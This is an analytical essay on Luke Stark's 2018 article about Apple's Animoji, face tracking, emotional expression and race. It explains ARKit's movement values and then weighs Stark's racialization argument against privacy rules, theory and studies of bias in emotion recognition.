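# Luke Stark on race, emotion and facial animation in Apple's Animoji

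## Animoji, face tracking and the question Stark asked

Luke Stark's *Facial recognition, emotion and race in animated social media* (2018) is a scholarly article about cartoon avatars that copy a phone user's facial movements. The best-known are Apple's Animoji, which are mostly animals and objects, and Memoji, which are human figures that users customise. The online journal First Monday published the article in an issue on emoji, *Volume 23, Number 9* (2018), dated 3 September. Crystal Abidin and Joel Gn introduced the issue, which also has articles on emoji as art, Chinese stickers, and Facebook reactions in racist discourse in Belgium. Stark wrote about a newer kind of picture, which moves because a camera is measuring somebody's face.

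In the abstract, Stark names the iPhone X, the Samsung Galaxy S9, and several products that run on such phones: Animoji and Memoji, Samsung's AR Emoji, and the masks and filters in Facebook Messenger. He treats these products as uses of facial recognition that translate emotional expression into "mediated socially legible forms". He asks whether these systems carry racializing logics, meaning roughly whether they help to produce or reinforce racial categories, and how the data they gather on emotional expression might interact with classification by identity.

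Stark writes in the abstract that the paper critiques how these systems "classify and categorize racial identities in human faces", as though they plainly do so, but a sentence later he writes only of a "potential" for racializing logics. The account below of the article's argument is based on the abstract and on Stark's later restatements in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), a magazine essay that calls for a ban on nearly all facial recognition, and *Animation and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a conference paper that treats chatbots as animated characters.

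When the article came out, Stark was a postdoctoral fellow in sociology at Dartmouth College and a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. He later became an assistant professor at Western University in Ontario. His curriculum vitae (Stark, 2024) describes his book in progress as a history of affective computing and the digital quantification of emotion since the 1940s. He and Kate Crawford had already argued in *The Conservatism of Emoji* (2015) that emoji represent "emotional data of enormous interest to businesses in the digital economy". Someone who taps a laughing face records a feeling, or at least a displayed one, in a form that a company can count. With an Animoji, the phone measures the user's expression instead of having the user pick one from a menu.

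### From a face to a panda

Animoji arrived with the iPhone X, which went on sale in November 2017. Twelve were available at launch, including a panda, a robot and a pile of poop, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces 'Animoji' as iPhone X Exclusive Feature* (2017). The user chooses one in Apple's Messages app, talks and makes faces at the phone, and sends the resulting clip, with their voice, to a friend. Memoji and Samsung's AR Emoji followed in 2018.

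The iPhone X has a front-facing camera system, which Apple calls TrueDepth, that projects a pattern of infrared dots onto the face and uses them to measure how far away each part of the face is. It records these distances in an image called a depth map. According to Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, the system projects over 30,000 dots when the phone checks its owner's identity. For an Animoji, the phone passes depth data and ordinary video to ARKit, Apple's toolkit for augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a camera's view of the world.

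Once the software has found a face in the picture, ARKit keeps adjusting a generic three-dimensional face model to match the dimensions, shape and current expression of the person in front of the camera, according to Apple's developer page *ARFaceAnchor*.

ARKit then reduces the expression to a list of numbers, or movement values, which Apple calls blend shape coefficients. Apple's developer documentation page *ARFaceAnchor.BlendShapeLocation* lists 52: 27 for the mouth and jaw, 14 for the eyes, ten for the eyebrows, cheeks and nose, and one for the tongue. Each value ranges from 0.0, the feature's resting position, to 1.0, its maximum movement.

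What remains is to move the cartoon. In the usual technique, an artist prepares the character at rest and again with each movement at its extreme, and the software mixes these versions in proportion to the values. For any one point on the character's surface:

new position = resting position + (w₁ × d₁) + (w₂ × d₂) + …

Here each w is a movement value, and each d is the distance and direction the point travels when that movement is at its maximum. The phone repeats the calculation for every frame, so the character appears to move with the user.

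Suppose somebody gives the phone a slightly lopsided smile. ARKit might return 0.8 for `mouthSmileLeft`, 0.6 for `mouthSmileRight` and 0.1 for `jawOpen`, with most of the other values near zero. (The numbers are invented, but the names and the scale are Apple's.) If the panda's full smile lifts each corner of its mouth by ten units, the left corner rises by eight and the right by six, so the panda's smile is slightly lopsided too. If a fully open jaw drops the chin by twenty units, the chin drops by two. Apple defines `mouthSmileLeft` as "upward movement of the left corner of the mouth". The definition doesn't mention pleasure, even though the name contains the word "smile".

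The software does not use the shape of the user's face to animate the cartoon. In 2018 the programming blog Worth Doing Badly described reverse-engineering Apple's software in an attempt to run Animoji on a 2013 iPad. The blogger found that Memoji use only the movement values and ignore the fitted model of the face. A broad face and a narrow one with the same values would therefore move the cartoon identically.

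Earlier in the process, the tracker does need the individual face, because it cannot measure how far an eyebrow has risen without an estimate of where that eyebrow normally sits. One of the blogger's error messages concerned a neural network for "identity fitting", and in face modelling "identity" usually means a person's stable facial shape rather than a passing expression. This matters for Stark's question about race because the phone does measure the features that a racial classification would draw on, but the instructions sent to the panda leave them out.

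Apple first offered Animoji only on the iPhone X, and reviewers soon doubted that the phone's depth camera was the reason for the restriction. On 15 November 2017, The Next Web (2017) discussed a video in which Animoji kept working with the TrueDepth camera covered. The writer saw no loss of quality at first glance, and guessed that the ordinary camera did most of the face tracking while the depth sensor added fine detail. Others suspected Apple of holding the feature back to sell the new phone.

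The blogger at Worth Doing Badly later went to a shop to compare the iPhone X with the Galaxy S9, which has no depth camera, and found the tracking about equally good. Both phones lost the face when the blogger's head turned to the side. Apple's avatars tended toward symmetry, so raising one eyebrow raised both of the cartoon's. Samsung's could wink properly, but their eyes were often different sizes. According to the blogger, the old iPad failed because its processors were too weak.

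Apple has since dropped the requirement for a depth camera. According to Apple's *ARFaceTrackingConfiguration*, face tracking has worked since iOS 14, the 2020 version of the iPhone's operating system, on devices with the company's machine-learning chip. The sceptics were therefore right that face tracking does not need depth sensing, whatever Apple's motive was in 2017. In 2026 Apple still maintains the face-tracking tools that Animoji and Memoji run on, so Stark's questions now apply to far more devices than the one expensive phone that prompted them.

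### Five things software can do with a face

Engineers usually use the term "facial recognition" only for matching a face to a stored identity. Stark uses it considerably more broadly, and much of the disagreement over whether his argument fits Animoji depends on which meaning a person has in mind.

| Operation | What the software works out | Does Animoji do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | Whether there is a face in the picture, and where | Yes |
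| Face tracking | How the face is moving from moment to moment | Yes |
| Identity matching | Whether the face belongs to a known person | No (Face ID does) |
| Emotion recognition | Which emotion, such as anger, to assign to the face | No |
| Race classification | Which racial category to assign to the face | No |

Face ID, which unlocks the phone, is the most likely source of confusion because it uses the same camera. Gizmodo complained that earlier press reports had confused it with ARKit, although the two are separate and ARKit's data is not good enough to unlock a phone. iMore's *ARKit face tracking FUD and what you need to know* compares face tracking to a touchscreen, which lets an app register where and how a finger presses the glass but not identify the fingerprint. Face tracking likewise registers what a face is doing without identifying whose face it is.

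None of ARKit's 52 movement values is a label for an emotion or a race, and Apple documents no such label among ARKit's other outputs. The friend who receives an Animoji decides whether the panda looks happy. A developer could write a program that takes the movement values as input and returns "happy" or "angry", and that program would be doing emotion recognition.

Stark's description of facial recognition only partly fits Animoji. His 2019 essay says these technologies assign numerical values to schematic representations of the face and then compare those values. The first step closely matches what ARKit does. The comparison he needs is harder to find, because ARKit measures a face against its own resting position and does not rank it against other people's. He also writes that the 2018 article looked at animation "grounded in systems like Apple's FaceID", which is loose because Animoji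 use Face ID's camera but not its matching. But his broad usage is deliberate. He locates the harm in attaching numbers to faces at all, so whether they are used to unlock a phone or animate a cartoon character makes little difference to his argument.

### What stays on the phone and what other apps receive

Apple's rules make the same distinction between matching and tracking, and they are strict for Face ID. The phone encrypts its mathematical representations of the owner's face with a key that only the Secure Enclave, a walled-off part of the processor, can use. Apple's *Face ID & Privacy* (2025) states that this data never leaves the device, not even for an iCloud backup. A banking app that uses Face ID to confirm a customer's identity is notified only whether the match succeeded.

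Face-tracking data is less restricted than Face ID data. Once a user has granted an app access to the camera, the app can receive live images from the front of the phone and run face tracking on them. According to Apple's *Camera and ARKit & Privacy*, it can also "combine, use, and store" ARKit data with camera data. Apple tells developers in *blendShapes* that they can record an expression as a set of movement values and reuse it later, and that this record is more portable than the three-dimensional mesh. Neither of the two privacy pages mentions Animoji, which is Apple's own feature, so they explain what happens to Face ID data and what other companies can obtain, but not what Apple itself might retain from an Animoji session.

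Those other companies must accept Apple's developer agreement, which limits what they may do. It defines "Face Data" broadly enough to cover meshes, facial landmarks and even data from an uploaded photograph. Developers need the user's consent before they collect any user data, and may not derive data from a device to uniquely identify its user. Pixel Envy's *New App Store Review Guidelines Cover Face ID, ARKit, and More* highlights two further bans, one on using ARKit's facial mapping to identify other people or guess at their profiles, and one on mining the data.

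Advocacy groups questioned from the start whether Apple could enforce such rules. In November 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that a developer with the user's permission could send face data to its own servers. MacRumors' *Privacy Experts Raise Concerns Over iOS Developer Access* (2017) also reported Apple's reply that it reviews apps before publication, audits them and can remove offenders from the App Store. Removal is a real sanction, but Apple can apply it only to misuse it discovers, and misuse on a developer's private server is hard to detect.

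In 2019, Stark added that animations like Animoji improve the ability of facial recognition technologies "to recognize all human faces", but he did not explain how. According to Apple, Face ID data from its millions of users is not pooled in a central store, and its rules forbid developers from training recognition systems on faces collected through their apps. The claim is therefore unsupported for Animoji. It is plausible for the industry, because an app maker that broke Apple's rules, or another company with looser ones, could train a recognition system on faces collected through a playful filter.

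His question about emotional data and identity is better founded, and he was not alone in raising it. At the end of November 2017, nine months before his article, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler worried that companies might one day use data from the TrueDepth camera to infer a person's race, gender or sexuality, or to detect depression from facial expressions, as MacRumors' *Privacy Advocates and Devs Raise Concerns About Third-Party App Access* (2017) reported. Face tracking adds little to the risk of inferring identity, because an app with camera access already has the user's picture, and software that sorts people by race can work from a picture. It does add a running record of expression, divided into 52 labelled quantities. An app that receives the picture and the record together has the data to link them, and to treat the same raised eyebrow differently depending on whose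 face it belongs to.

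## How animated faces simplify emotional expression

An app that tracks faces records in detail how somebody's face moved, but it is less clear whether it also records their emotions. That depends largely on what Stark meant by "translating" emotional expression into "mediated socially legible forms". A mediated form reaches other people through something in between, here a phone and a cartoon. It is socially legible if those people can tell what the sender is expressing.

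The lopsided smile in the earlier example measured 0.8 on the left and 0.6 on the right. The friend who receives the clip sees only the panda's version and reads it as a smile, perhaps a wry one, because cartoon smiles are familiar. The abstract is clearly right up to this point. Its word "translating" is harder to assess, because a translation can lose part of the original or add to it.

### Performer and puppeteer

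Stark later adopted a definition of animation from Teri Silvio, an anthropologist who studied puppetry and its fans in Taiwan. Silvio defines it as "the projection of qualities perceived as human", such as life, will and personality, outside the self and into the surroundings. This definition covers puppets, comic books and online avatars.

Silvio contrasts animation with performance. A performer normally plays one role at a time with one body, and the audience identifies with the performer or envies them. An animated character may have dozens of makers, and it seems alive partly because the audience imagines that it is. Gershon and McGlothlin (2025), in *The Animated Turn*, point out that a question like "What is Snoopy's genuine self?" makes no sense, although people often ask it about actors. Silvio noticed the difference when she interviewed fans who dressed up as puppet characters. She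 told Ilana Gershon that they would say "It's like the character is with me", but never that they felt they were the character.

An Animoji user is partly performing and partly animating. The user's own face and voice drive the panda, as an actor's would, but Apple's designers decided how the panda's widest smile looks. Silvio allowed for such mixtures in her 2010 article *Animation: The New Performance?* In passages that a reader copied to the annotation site Hypothesis, she observes that motion capture depends on a human body, and that performance and animation are even harder to separate in practice than in theory.

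Animation simplifies the expressions that Animoji convey. Silvio calls animated characters "ciphers", partial depictions in which particular visual features stand for particular traits. Stark quotes a digital animation textbook's claim that an abstract character with a simplified face can show emotion more clearly, through "amplification via simplification". An Animoji panda's smile leaves out the sender's wrinkles, stubble and tired skin, so it may be easier to read than the sender's own smile, but it gives the recipient less information about the sender.

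Even so, an Animoji simplifies a user's expression less than an emoji does. Silvio describes the emoticon as "an icon of generic affect, rather than individual identity", and everyone who taps the laughing face sends the same laugh. An Animoji panda keeps the unevenness and timing of the user's own smile.

### A grammar for the face

Stark explains how computers simplify human activity using the computer scientist Philip Agre's idea of a grammar of action, the fixed set of units and rules by which a computer system represents an activity. Animoji fit this idea well, with the 52 movements as the units and the weighted sum that moves each point of the cartoon as the rule for combining them. The system cannot convey any part of an expression that falls outside this grammar. Because all 52 values describe movements, for example, none of them can record a blush. Someone who smiles while blushing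 with embarrassment will send the same panda as someone who makes the same smile in triumph.

Agre was at least as interested in how such a system changes the activity. *Surveillance and capture* (Agre, 1994) contrasts the familiar image of Big Brother watching with what Agre called capture, in which people's activities are reorganised so that computers can track them in real time. Agre (2001) ties the idea to traditional methods of redesigning work. A warehouse that changes its staff's jobs by making them scan every box at every step, so that a computer can track their work, would be an example of capture.

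Animoji are a weak case of capture. Users adapt to the tracker a little, because they have to keep facing the camera and may exaggerate a small expression until the panda shows it. But Stark notes, following Agre, that keeping people within a grammar of action takes some combination of technical, social and legal constraints. An Animoji user faces only the technical ones, for a clip limited to ten seconds when the feature came out, and can then put the phone down. An employer who scored call-centre staff on their smiles would come much closer to capture as Agre described it.

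In the 2024 paper Stark also recalls his earlier argument, most likely from the Animoji article, that animation and bureaucracy both reduce complicated things to "legible, manipulable data". A tax form reduces a family's year to a few boxes, so that an official who has never met the family can work out what it owes. Movement values do something similar for a smile. Once a smile is recorded as 0.8 and 0.6, a programmer can store it, halve it, or transfer it from the panda to the robot. Somebody has to decide how, where and when to simplify, and Stark calls these decisions "fraught".

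The comparison is useful, but it leaves out that the tax office then demands money, while the panda's numbers only move a drawing. Simplifying a face this way becomes serious when somebody uses the result to make a decision about the person, and the comparison gives no reason to think that sending a panda to a friend involves such a decision.

### Exaggerated emotion as a racial stereotype

Stark connects simplification to race through stereotypes, which he writes that flattened forms of representation almost always rely on. Gershon and McGlothlin, again following Silvio, distinguish stereotypes that project onto other people what one disowns in oneself from stereotypes that sort characters into a set of types, as star signs do. Animoji's menu, which includes a fox, a pig and a robot, looks like the second kind, which need not demean anybody.

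The literary critic Sianne Ngai gives a reason to expect worse where emotion is involved. In her book *Ugly Feelings* (2005), which *Fat Bodies/Thin Critique* (2013) quotes at length, she uses the term "animatedness" for the "exaggeratedly emotional, hyperexpressive" image of most racially marked people in American culture. Ngai plays on several senses of "animated": alive, lively, and made as a cartoon. Calling somebody lively is usually a compliment, but Altieri explains in *Ugly Feelings, Powerful Sensibilities* (2006) that animatedness loses these positive associations in racialized contexts.

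One of Ngai's examples is Topsy, the enslaved girl in Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. When a writer shows a Black character as effusive and spontaneous, readers come to see the excitement as something her body does by itself, and can then take it as a visible sign of what Black people are naturally like. In Ngai's terms, emotional qualities slide into bodily ones. The person also begins to resemble a puppet moved by somebody else, a point Lauren Michele Jackson brings out in Real Life's *E•MO•JIS*. Ngai also discusses the opposite stereotype, of Asian people as silent and impossible to read. Both stereotypes rest on an assumption about how easily an outsider can read a group's feelings, so Ngai's work is more relevant to "socially legible forms" than it might first appear.

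Jackson applies the argument to reaction GIFs, the short looping clips that people post in place of their own reactions. She points out that Black people are overrepresented in the GIFs that non-Black users choose. For example, a non-Black user who wants to look outrageously shocked borrows a Black person's face.

Stark's 2024 claim is very close to Ngai's. He writes that visual cartoons often depend on caricature, and that emotional expression, because of "its emphasis on the physicality of the body", is especially prone to stereotyping that reinforces racial and gender hierarchies. This explains why he would raise race when discussing a product full of animals. But the argument only partly applies to Animoji. A reaction GIF shows a real Black person's face, while an Animoji user controls a panda with their own. Memoji are closer to the GIF case, because they are human figures and users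 can build ones that look nothing like themselves. Ngai's examples also come from fiction and television, so they are good evidence of what American audiences have learned to see in exaggerated emotion, but not of what people do with a face-tracking avatar.

### From a movement to a feeling

The word "smile" can refer to a movement, an expression or a feeling, and much confusion about Animoji comes from conflating them. The movement is the rise of the mouth's corners, measured here as 0.8 and 0.6. The expression is what the friend receiving the clip sees in that movement, such as wry amusement. The feeling is what the sender feels, who may be amused or may be hiding misery. Apple's software handles the movement and the friend interprets the expression, so the clip can work without anyone establishing what the sender feels.

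Now suppose a developer wants to identify the user's feeling and writes a rule that returns "happy" if the average of the two smile values is above 0.5. The average here is 0.7, so the program returns "happy". This simple arithmetic relies on an assumption about what emotions are.

In *The Ethics of Emotion in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey (2021) classify emotion AI systems by the model of emotion they use and by their proxy data, which is what the software measures in place of the emotion itself. Proxies include facial expressions, blood flow, tone of voice and the emoji people choose. Royer (2021), in *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems (Research Summary)*, sets out the families of theory that Stark and Hoey describe. The developer's rule holds up very differently under each family.

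Some theorists hold that an emotion is a conscious experience. If so, the smile values are at best a symptom of happiness, and only the sender knows whether they feel happy. Others think of emotions mainly as judgments about something: a person is amused at a joke or angry at an insult. The software would then need data on what the sender was smiling at, which none of the 52 values provides.

The rule looks reasonable only under Basic Emotion Theory, which belongs to a further family of theories that treat emotions as built-in motives that drive behaviour. The psychologist Paul Ekman developed the theory in the 1970s. It holds that each of a small number of basic emotions has its own bodily signals, such as a facial expression, and that these signals are the same everywhere. According to Royer, most commercial emotion recognition relies on this theory despite its "shaky scientific grounding",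 because it suits software so well. Developers can build the theory into a program with one line of code, even if they have never heard of Ekman.

The rule also assumes that people show what they feel, and that 0.5 is the right threshold for everybody. A shop assistant smiling at a rude customer would come out as happy. (Whether such software makes more mistakes with some racial groups than with others is a separate question.)

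Stark and Hoey (2019) warned in an earlier conference abstract, *The Ethics of Emotion in AI Systems*, that models of this kind involve a claim to "a descriptive power that is also a prescriptive power". If a score depends on looking happy, people will learn to produce the face that scores well, whatever they feel. This is Agre's capture applied to emotion. The prediction is plausible for hiring or customer service, where the score would matter to people, but Stark and Hoey argue for it in the abstract without measuring whether anybody's behaviour has changed.

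### Playing with the mask

Software can animate a panda's smile without any of these assumptions. Apple claims only, in *Record with Memoji in Clips*, that Memoji "mirror your facial expressions", and mirroring does not require a theory of emotion. This is a good objection. The claim in Stark's abstract survives it if the claim is that Animoji turn a user's expressions into cartoon expressions that others can read, but is wrong if taken to mean that Animoji detect what users feel.

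Users also know that they are wearing a mask. MacRumors' *Animoji Karaoke Takes Over Social Media Following iPhone X Launch* (2017) describes a cat, a fox, a pig and a rooster singing "Bohemian Rhapsody", and Emojipedia's *Animoji* mentions a visual-effects artist who added Animoji to *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan*. Nobody would assume that the singer feels the anguish on the rooster's face. A company that mined such clips for users' feelings would collect a lot of pretend emotion, which makes the data less valuable and any conclusions from it less trustworthy.

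Stark could still reply that even users who know it is a game can express irony only through the movements that the system registers and the cartoon can show. For example, Apple's avatars tended to raise both eyebrows when the user raised one, which spoiled a standard way of looking sceptical.

Emotional expression can also go into the voice, which the clip carries as sound. The best evidence comes from Herring, Dainas and colleagues (2020), who used quantitative methods and close reading in *Animoji Performances* to study how people spoke in clips shared publicly on YouTube and Twitter in the first 14 months after the iPhone X went on sale. Speakers changed their vocal quality, intonation, rhythm and choice of words to put on playful performances, which varied with the Animoji and with the genders of the speaker and the character. The researchers conclude that a clip's effect depends heavily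 on the voice. This counts against a strong version of Stark's view, because even if the face is reduced to 52 numbers, the voice still carries much of the expression.

Public clips are probably showier than the ones people send privately. Herring, Dainas and colleagues also interviewed users for *If I'm Close with Them, It Wouldn't Be Weird* (2020), and the users said they sent Animoji mostly to partners, close friends and siblings. When asked to match characters with relationships, they reserved the pile of poop for people they were close to and thought the cat and the robot were safer for everyone else.

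The study of public clips also found some performances that invoked stereotypes denigrating "members of certain groups". This supports Stark's worry that cartoon masks and stereotypes go together, though the phrase does not single out race. The finding also points to a different cause from the one he emphasises. Herring and colleagues were studying speech, which face tracking does not simplify, so the speakers brought these stereotypes with them. The mask may have encouraged the stereotypes, since a cartoon with few details leaves the speaker to invent a character, and a stock accent is a quick way to do that. Testing this would require comparing the clips with ordinary videos of the same people joking.

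## Whether measuring faces produces racial categories

In those public clips the stereotypes came from the speakers. Stark also makes a bolder claim about the software: turning a face into numbers helps to produce racial categories, whatever people then do with the cartoon. His 2018 abstract raises this only as a possibility. The argument for it is in the 2019 essay, where Stark writes that the fundamental problem with facial recognition technologies is that they "attach numerical values to the human face at all". It runs roughly as follows:

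1. These systems assign numbers to a schematic version of the face and compare the numbers.
2. Doing so strips away context and picks out a few features, which is what Stark means by essentialization.
3. All racism involves some form of essentialization.
4. Therefore the systems racialize people, even when they make no mistakes.

Stark treats race as categories that people invented and keep using. He cites an op-ed by more than 60 academics, who wrote that human genetic variation is real but does not match socially defined racial groups. He adds that variation in facial features doesn't determine a person's race either. A program that sorts faces by race therefore applies a social convention, however exact its measurements are.

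Stark takes his definition of racialization from the sociologist Marta Maria Maldonado, who defines it as "the production, reproduction of and contest over racial meanings", together with the social structures that those meanings become part of. Maldonado was writing about farm employers and Latino workers, and the title of the study, *‘It is their nature to do menial labour’* (2012), is a good example of essentializing. An employer who says this treats doing menial work as a trait of the workers and ignores who gets hired, at what pay and with what alternatives.

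### The missing premise

The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps. Copying a document is not forgery just because all forgery involves copying. Stark grants that "not all essentialization is racist", and his definition of essentialization, abstracting away context to focus on particular elements, also fits a shoe size. He needs a further reason to group measuring faces with racism.

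A recent argument close to Stark's has the same difficulty. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, Nina da Hora (2026) describes how a typical matching system processes a face. The system starts with a surveillance picture of about two million pixel values, locates five landmarks on the face, straightens it into a standard pose and reduces it to 512 numbers. It then calculates a single similarity score between these and another face's 512 numbers. If the score passes a threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person's.

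Da Hora thinks this reduction is harmful even before any error occurs, but concedes that if measurement were wrong regardless of history, "any measurement (a thermometer, a scale) would be violence". Da Hora answers that nobody can standardise faces from outside a history that has already treated some of them as normal and others as deviant. That is true, but people use thermometers inside the same history. The argument still needs a reason why measuring faces and bodies is different, and the obvious one is how institutions have used those measurements.

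Stark takes the idea that measuring faces produces racial categories from Simone Browne, a sociologist of surveillance. Browne (2010), in *Digital Epidermalization*, builds on the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon's idea of epidermalization, which Browne later described as "the imposition of race on the body". Fanon wrote that white people had woven him "out of a thousand details, anecdotes, stories". In the digital version, biometric systems, which identify people from their bodies, help impose race. They produce "a truth about the racial body" whatever the person concerned says, as Browne puts it in a passage quoted by Lentin (2017) in *Black sousveillance against ‘prototypical whiteness’*. Browne's examples include a technical paper on a gender classifier, which used the vocabulary of nineteenth-century race science to report that the classifier tended to class "Africans as males and Mongoloids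 as females".

Browne traces such sorting back to slavery. Greene's *Digital Dark Matters*, a review of Browne's 2015 book, describes the Book of Negroes. In it, British officials in 1783 listed some three thousand formerly enslaved people leaving New York, with descriptions such as "stout labourer". Many people fought to be listed because those left out risked re-enslavement. The example supports Browne's point that states can use records of bodies to decide how to treat people by race. It also shows that the same record could help formerly enslaved people secure their freedom or help slave-owners find them.

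The other source is Michel Foucault, who argued in a lecture of March 1976 that modern states manage whole populations through figures such as birth and death rates, and that racism divides those populations into "what must live and what must die", as Harcourt (2015) quotes him in *Introducing “Society Must Be Defended”*. Gooding-Williams (2015), in *Robert Gooding-Williams on Foucault and Modern Racism*, highlights Foucault's thesis that this is racism against the abnormal. Numbers matter here because somebody has to calculate what is normal before anyone can be classed as abnormal. Stark adds that numbers have a "charisma" that makes a group's subordination look like a fact of nature.

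Browne and Foucault give Stark a usable premise. In a society that already ranks people by race, when an institution with power over people turns their bodies into comparable numbers, the numbers tend to become a means of racial sorting. This premise makes his argument a good one against police databases and border controls, whatever their error rates.

Stark goes further, writing that these systems are "inevitably and always" a means of defining race, and that they would push even a society without racism toward racism. The second claim fits badly with the history he relies on, since a society without racism would not have that history. His best defence is that matching systems might produce new categories. Software that places similar faces close together makes it easy to draw a line between clusters and name each side. But somebody still has to draw the line and decide that the people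 on one side are worth less.

### Does the premise reach face tracking?

Browne's description of how computers code the body fits Animoji only in part. Browne writes that computers now code "performances of the body" as data, and a smile for the camera is such a performance. But Browne goes on in the same sentence to describe "unique templates" that computers sort with the help of a searchable database, and Animoji have neither. Foucault's account applies even less, because it concerns the power of states over life and death.

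Stark tries to close this gap with the technical claim that mapping parts of the face onto real people is inseparable from "quantitative comparison, ordering, and ranking". He is right that identity matching involves comparison, but a similarity score ranks candidates only by how much they resemble a picture. The claim is mostly wrong for face tracking, because the tracker compares the user's face with that same face at rest.

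Measurement still involves one comparison with other people, because ARKit fits a generic face model to each user. If the model's designers worked mainly from white faces, the tracker might fit other users less well and copy their expressions badly. Browne calls this kind of default "prototypical whiteness". It is the most plausible way for race to enter the measuring stage of an Animoji, and a researcher could test for it by filming people of different backgrounds making the same movements and comparing the tracker's values. But a poor fit would be a failure of accuracy, and Stark's main argument is supposed to hold even if the tracker is accurate for everyone.

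### Unequal accuracy

The complaint about accuracy was already well known when Stark's article appeared. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of politicians from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

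A follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found that all three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. That year the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 programs on a different task, identity matching. Many of them wrongly matched pairs of Asian or African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces, though the gap varied greatly between programs. These results are old, as is the software, but they show that companies can reduce such errors when somebody publishes them.

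Better accuracy would not satisfy Stark, and some activists think it could make matters worse. Santo (2024) writes in *Facing Identity* that many computer scientists responded to *Gender Shades* by calling for more pictures of Black and Brown people in training data. Tawana Petty, an organiser in Detroit, has worked instead to keep marginalised people invisible to the city's police cameras. A system that recognises Black residents more reliably also makes it easier for the police to follow them.

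Santo also objects that the call for better data assumes that facial features encode identities such as race or gender. This objection is strong against software that guesses someone's race or gender, but weaker against identity matching, which can tell one person from another without assuming that either belongs to a type.

### A fox, a Memoji and a Persona

Apple's avatars now range from animals to near-photographic likenesses of their users, so comparing them can show where race enters as the resemblance increases.

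A fox or a panda shows nothing of the user's skin or features, but Apple's advertising gave the animals racial overtones. Bose (2025), in *Digital Agents*, describes commercials in which the Black rap trio Migos appeared as a beagle, a fox and the pile of poop, the Black musician Childish Gambino as a blue alien, and the South Korean band HYUKOH as a bear, a chicken and a dragon. Bose contrasts these with the main iPhone X commercial, which had a mixed-race cast that was hard to place in any category and presented the face as a unique, "magical" password. In Bose's reading, Apple celebrated everyone's individuality in the realistic pictures and shifted the old stereotypes onto the cartoons.

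Face ID's marketing promised the opposite of what Stark fears, a machine that recognizes people only as individuals. Bose thinks such promises help to hide racial sorting elsewhere, especially in national security. The commercials are limited evidence about Animoji, though. The poop was already the best-known joke on Apple's Animoji menu, and a bear and a chicken are not obvious stereotypes of Koreans. Whatever racial meaning the characters have comes from the casting and from viewers who know who is singing, since the tracker would have moved the beagle the same way for anybody.

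Memoji users choose a skin tone from a menu, so the software doesn't need to infer race. Users can declare something like it themselves, truthfully or not. An experiment with ordinary emoji suggests how recipients might read that choice. In *Black or White but Never Neutral*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021) recruited 488 native English speakers in London, half of whom identified as Black and half as White. Participants read short tweets and had to say whether each author was Black or White, with no "unsure" option. The same tweet might end with a dark, light or yellow emoji, or with none. The researchers mixed in questions about age and gender to disguise what they were studying.

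When a tweet's wording gave no clue to the writer's race and there was no emoji, Black and White readers both split almost evenly between "Black" and "White". Readers chose "Black" 72% of the time when the emoji was dark, and "White" 64% of the time when it was light. Yellow emoji, which many people had defended as neutral, also made readers more likely to choose "White". That share rose by 13.11 percentage points among White readers, to about 64%, and by 6.76 points among Black readers, to about 56%. The researchers had predicted this effect only for Black readers.

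Robertson and colleagues suggest the effect may arise because yellow looks more like the lighter skin tones than the darker ones, or because readers associate a default with the group that Britain has historically treated as its default. The forced choice probably makes the effect look clearer than it would be in daily life, where a reader might not think about the author's race at all. The participants were also all Londoners, and a Memoji adds movement and a voice to the skin tone.

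Readers attached a racial meaning to a yellow cartoon because of its colour and its place among the alternatives, although no camera had measured anybody's face. This fits Maldonado's definition of racialization well, since people were producing and reproducing racial meanings. It also shows that such meanings can arise without facial measurement. This matters for Stark's argument because finding them in a Memoji would not be evidence that the tracker had put them there.

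Persona is the lifelike double that Apple's Vision Pro headset builds from a scan of the wearer's face, for use in video calls. Because it is meant to look like the wearer, it shows the other person the features that a racial classification would draw on. If the software lightened the wearer's skin or narrowed their nose, it would be imposing a norm on their face fairly literally, and Browne's term would fit. If it reproduced those features faithfully, callers would see roughly what they see on an ordinary video call, which hardly anyone calls racializing just because it reveals people's apparent race. Stark's argument must also count against the faithful Persona, since making one still begins by turning a face into numbers. That conclusion is hard to accept unless somebody uses the scan for more than the call.

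### Combining emotion with identity

The other question in Stark's abstract, about combining emotional data with identity, is easier to test because researchers can check whether emotion recognition software treats the same expression differently on different faces.

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two leading emotion recognition programs, each trained on a widely used collection of labelled faces. They ran the programs on FairFace, 108,000 photographs that human annotators had sorted by apparent race, and drew a sample of 2,650 results. They then counted how many of the faces labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted by the programs were smiling or had no expression.

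| Apparent race | Smiling, among faces labelled negative | Neutral, among faces labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% |

Every difference from white faces in the table was statistically significant except the one for smiling Latino faces. For Middle Eastern faces, the neutral share (51.4%) was also significantly higher, but the smiling share did not differ significantly. Adding the two columns shows that 84% of the Black faces labelled negative were smiling or neutral, compared with 56% of the white faces labelled negative.

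These percentages are shares of the negative labels, so they do not mean that the programs took a third of smiling Black people for angry or sad. They depend partly on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a program wrongly gives a negative label to 10% of smiling faces and rightly gives one to 60% of frowning faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 50 smiling and 50 frowning people, it labels 5 smiling and 30 frowning faces negative, so 14% of its negative labels go to smiling people. In a group of 80 smiling and 20 frowning people, the numbers are 8 and 12, so the share rises to 40% even though the program treats both groups identically. Khan and Stinson's test depends on an unbiased program producing equal shares, which would happen only if the groups' expressions were similar. Their audit gives good reason to suspect bias but does not measure its size.

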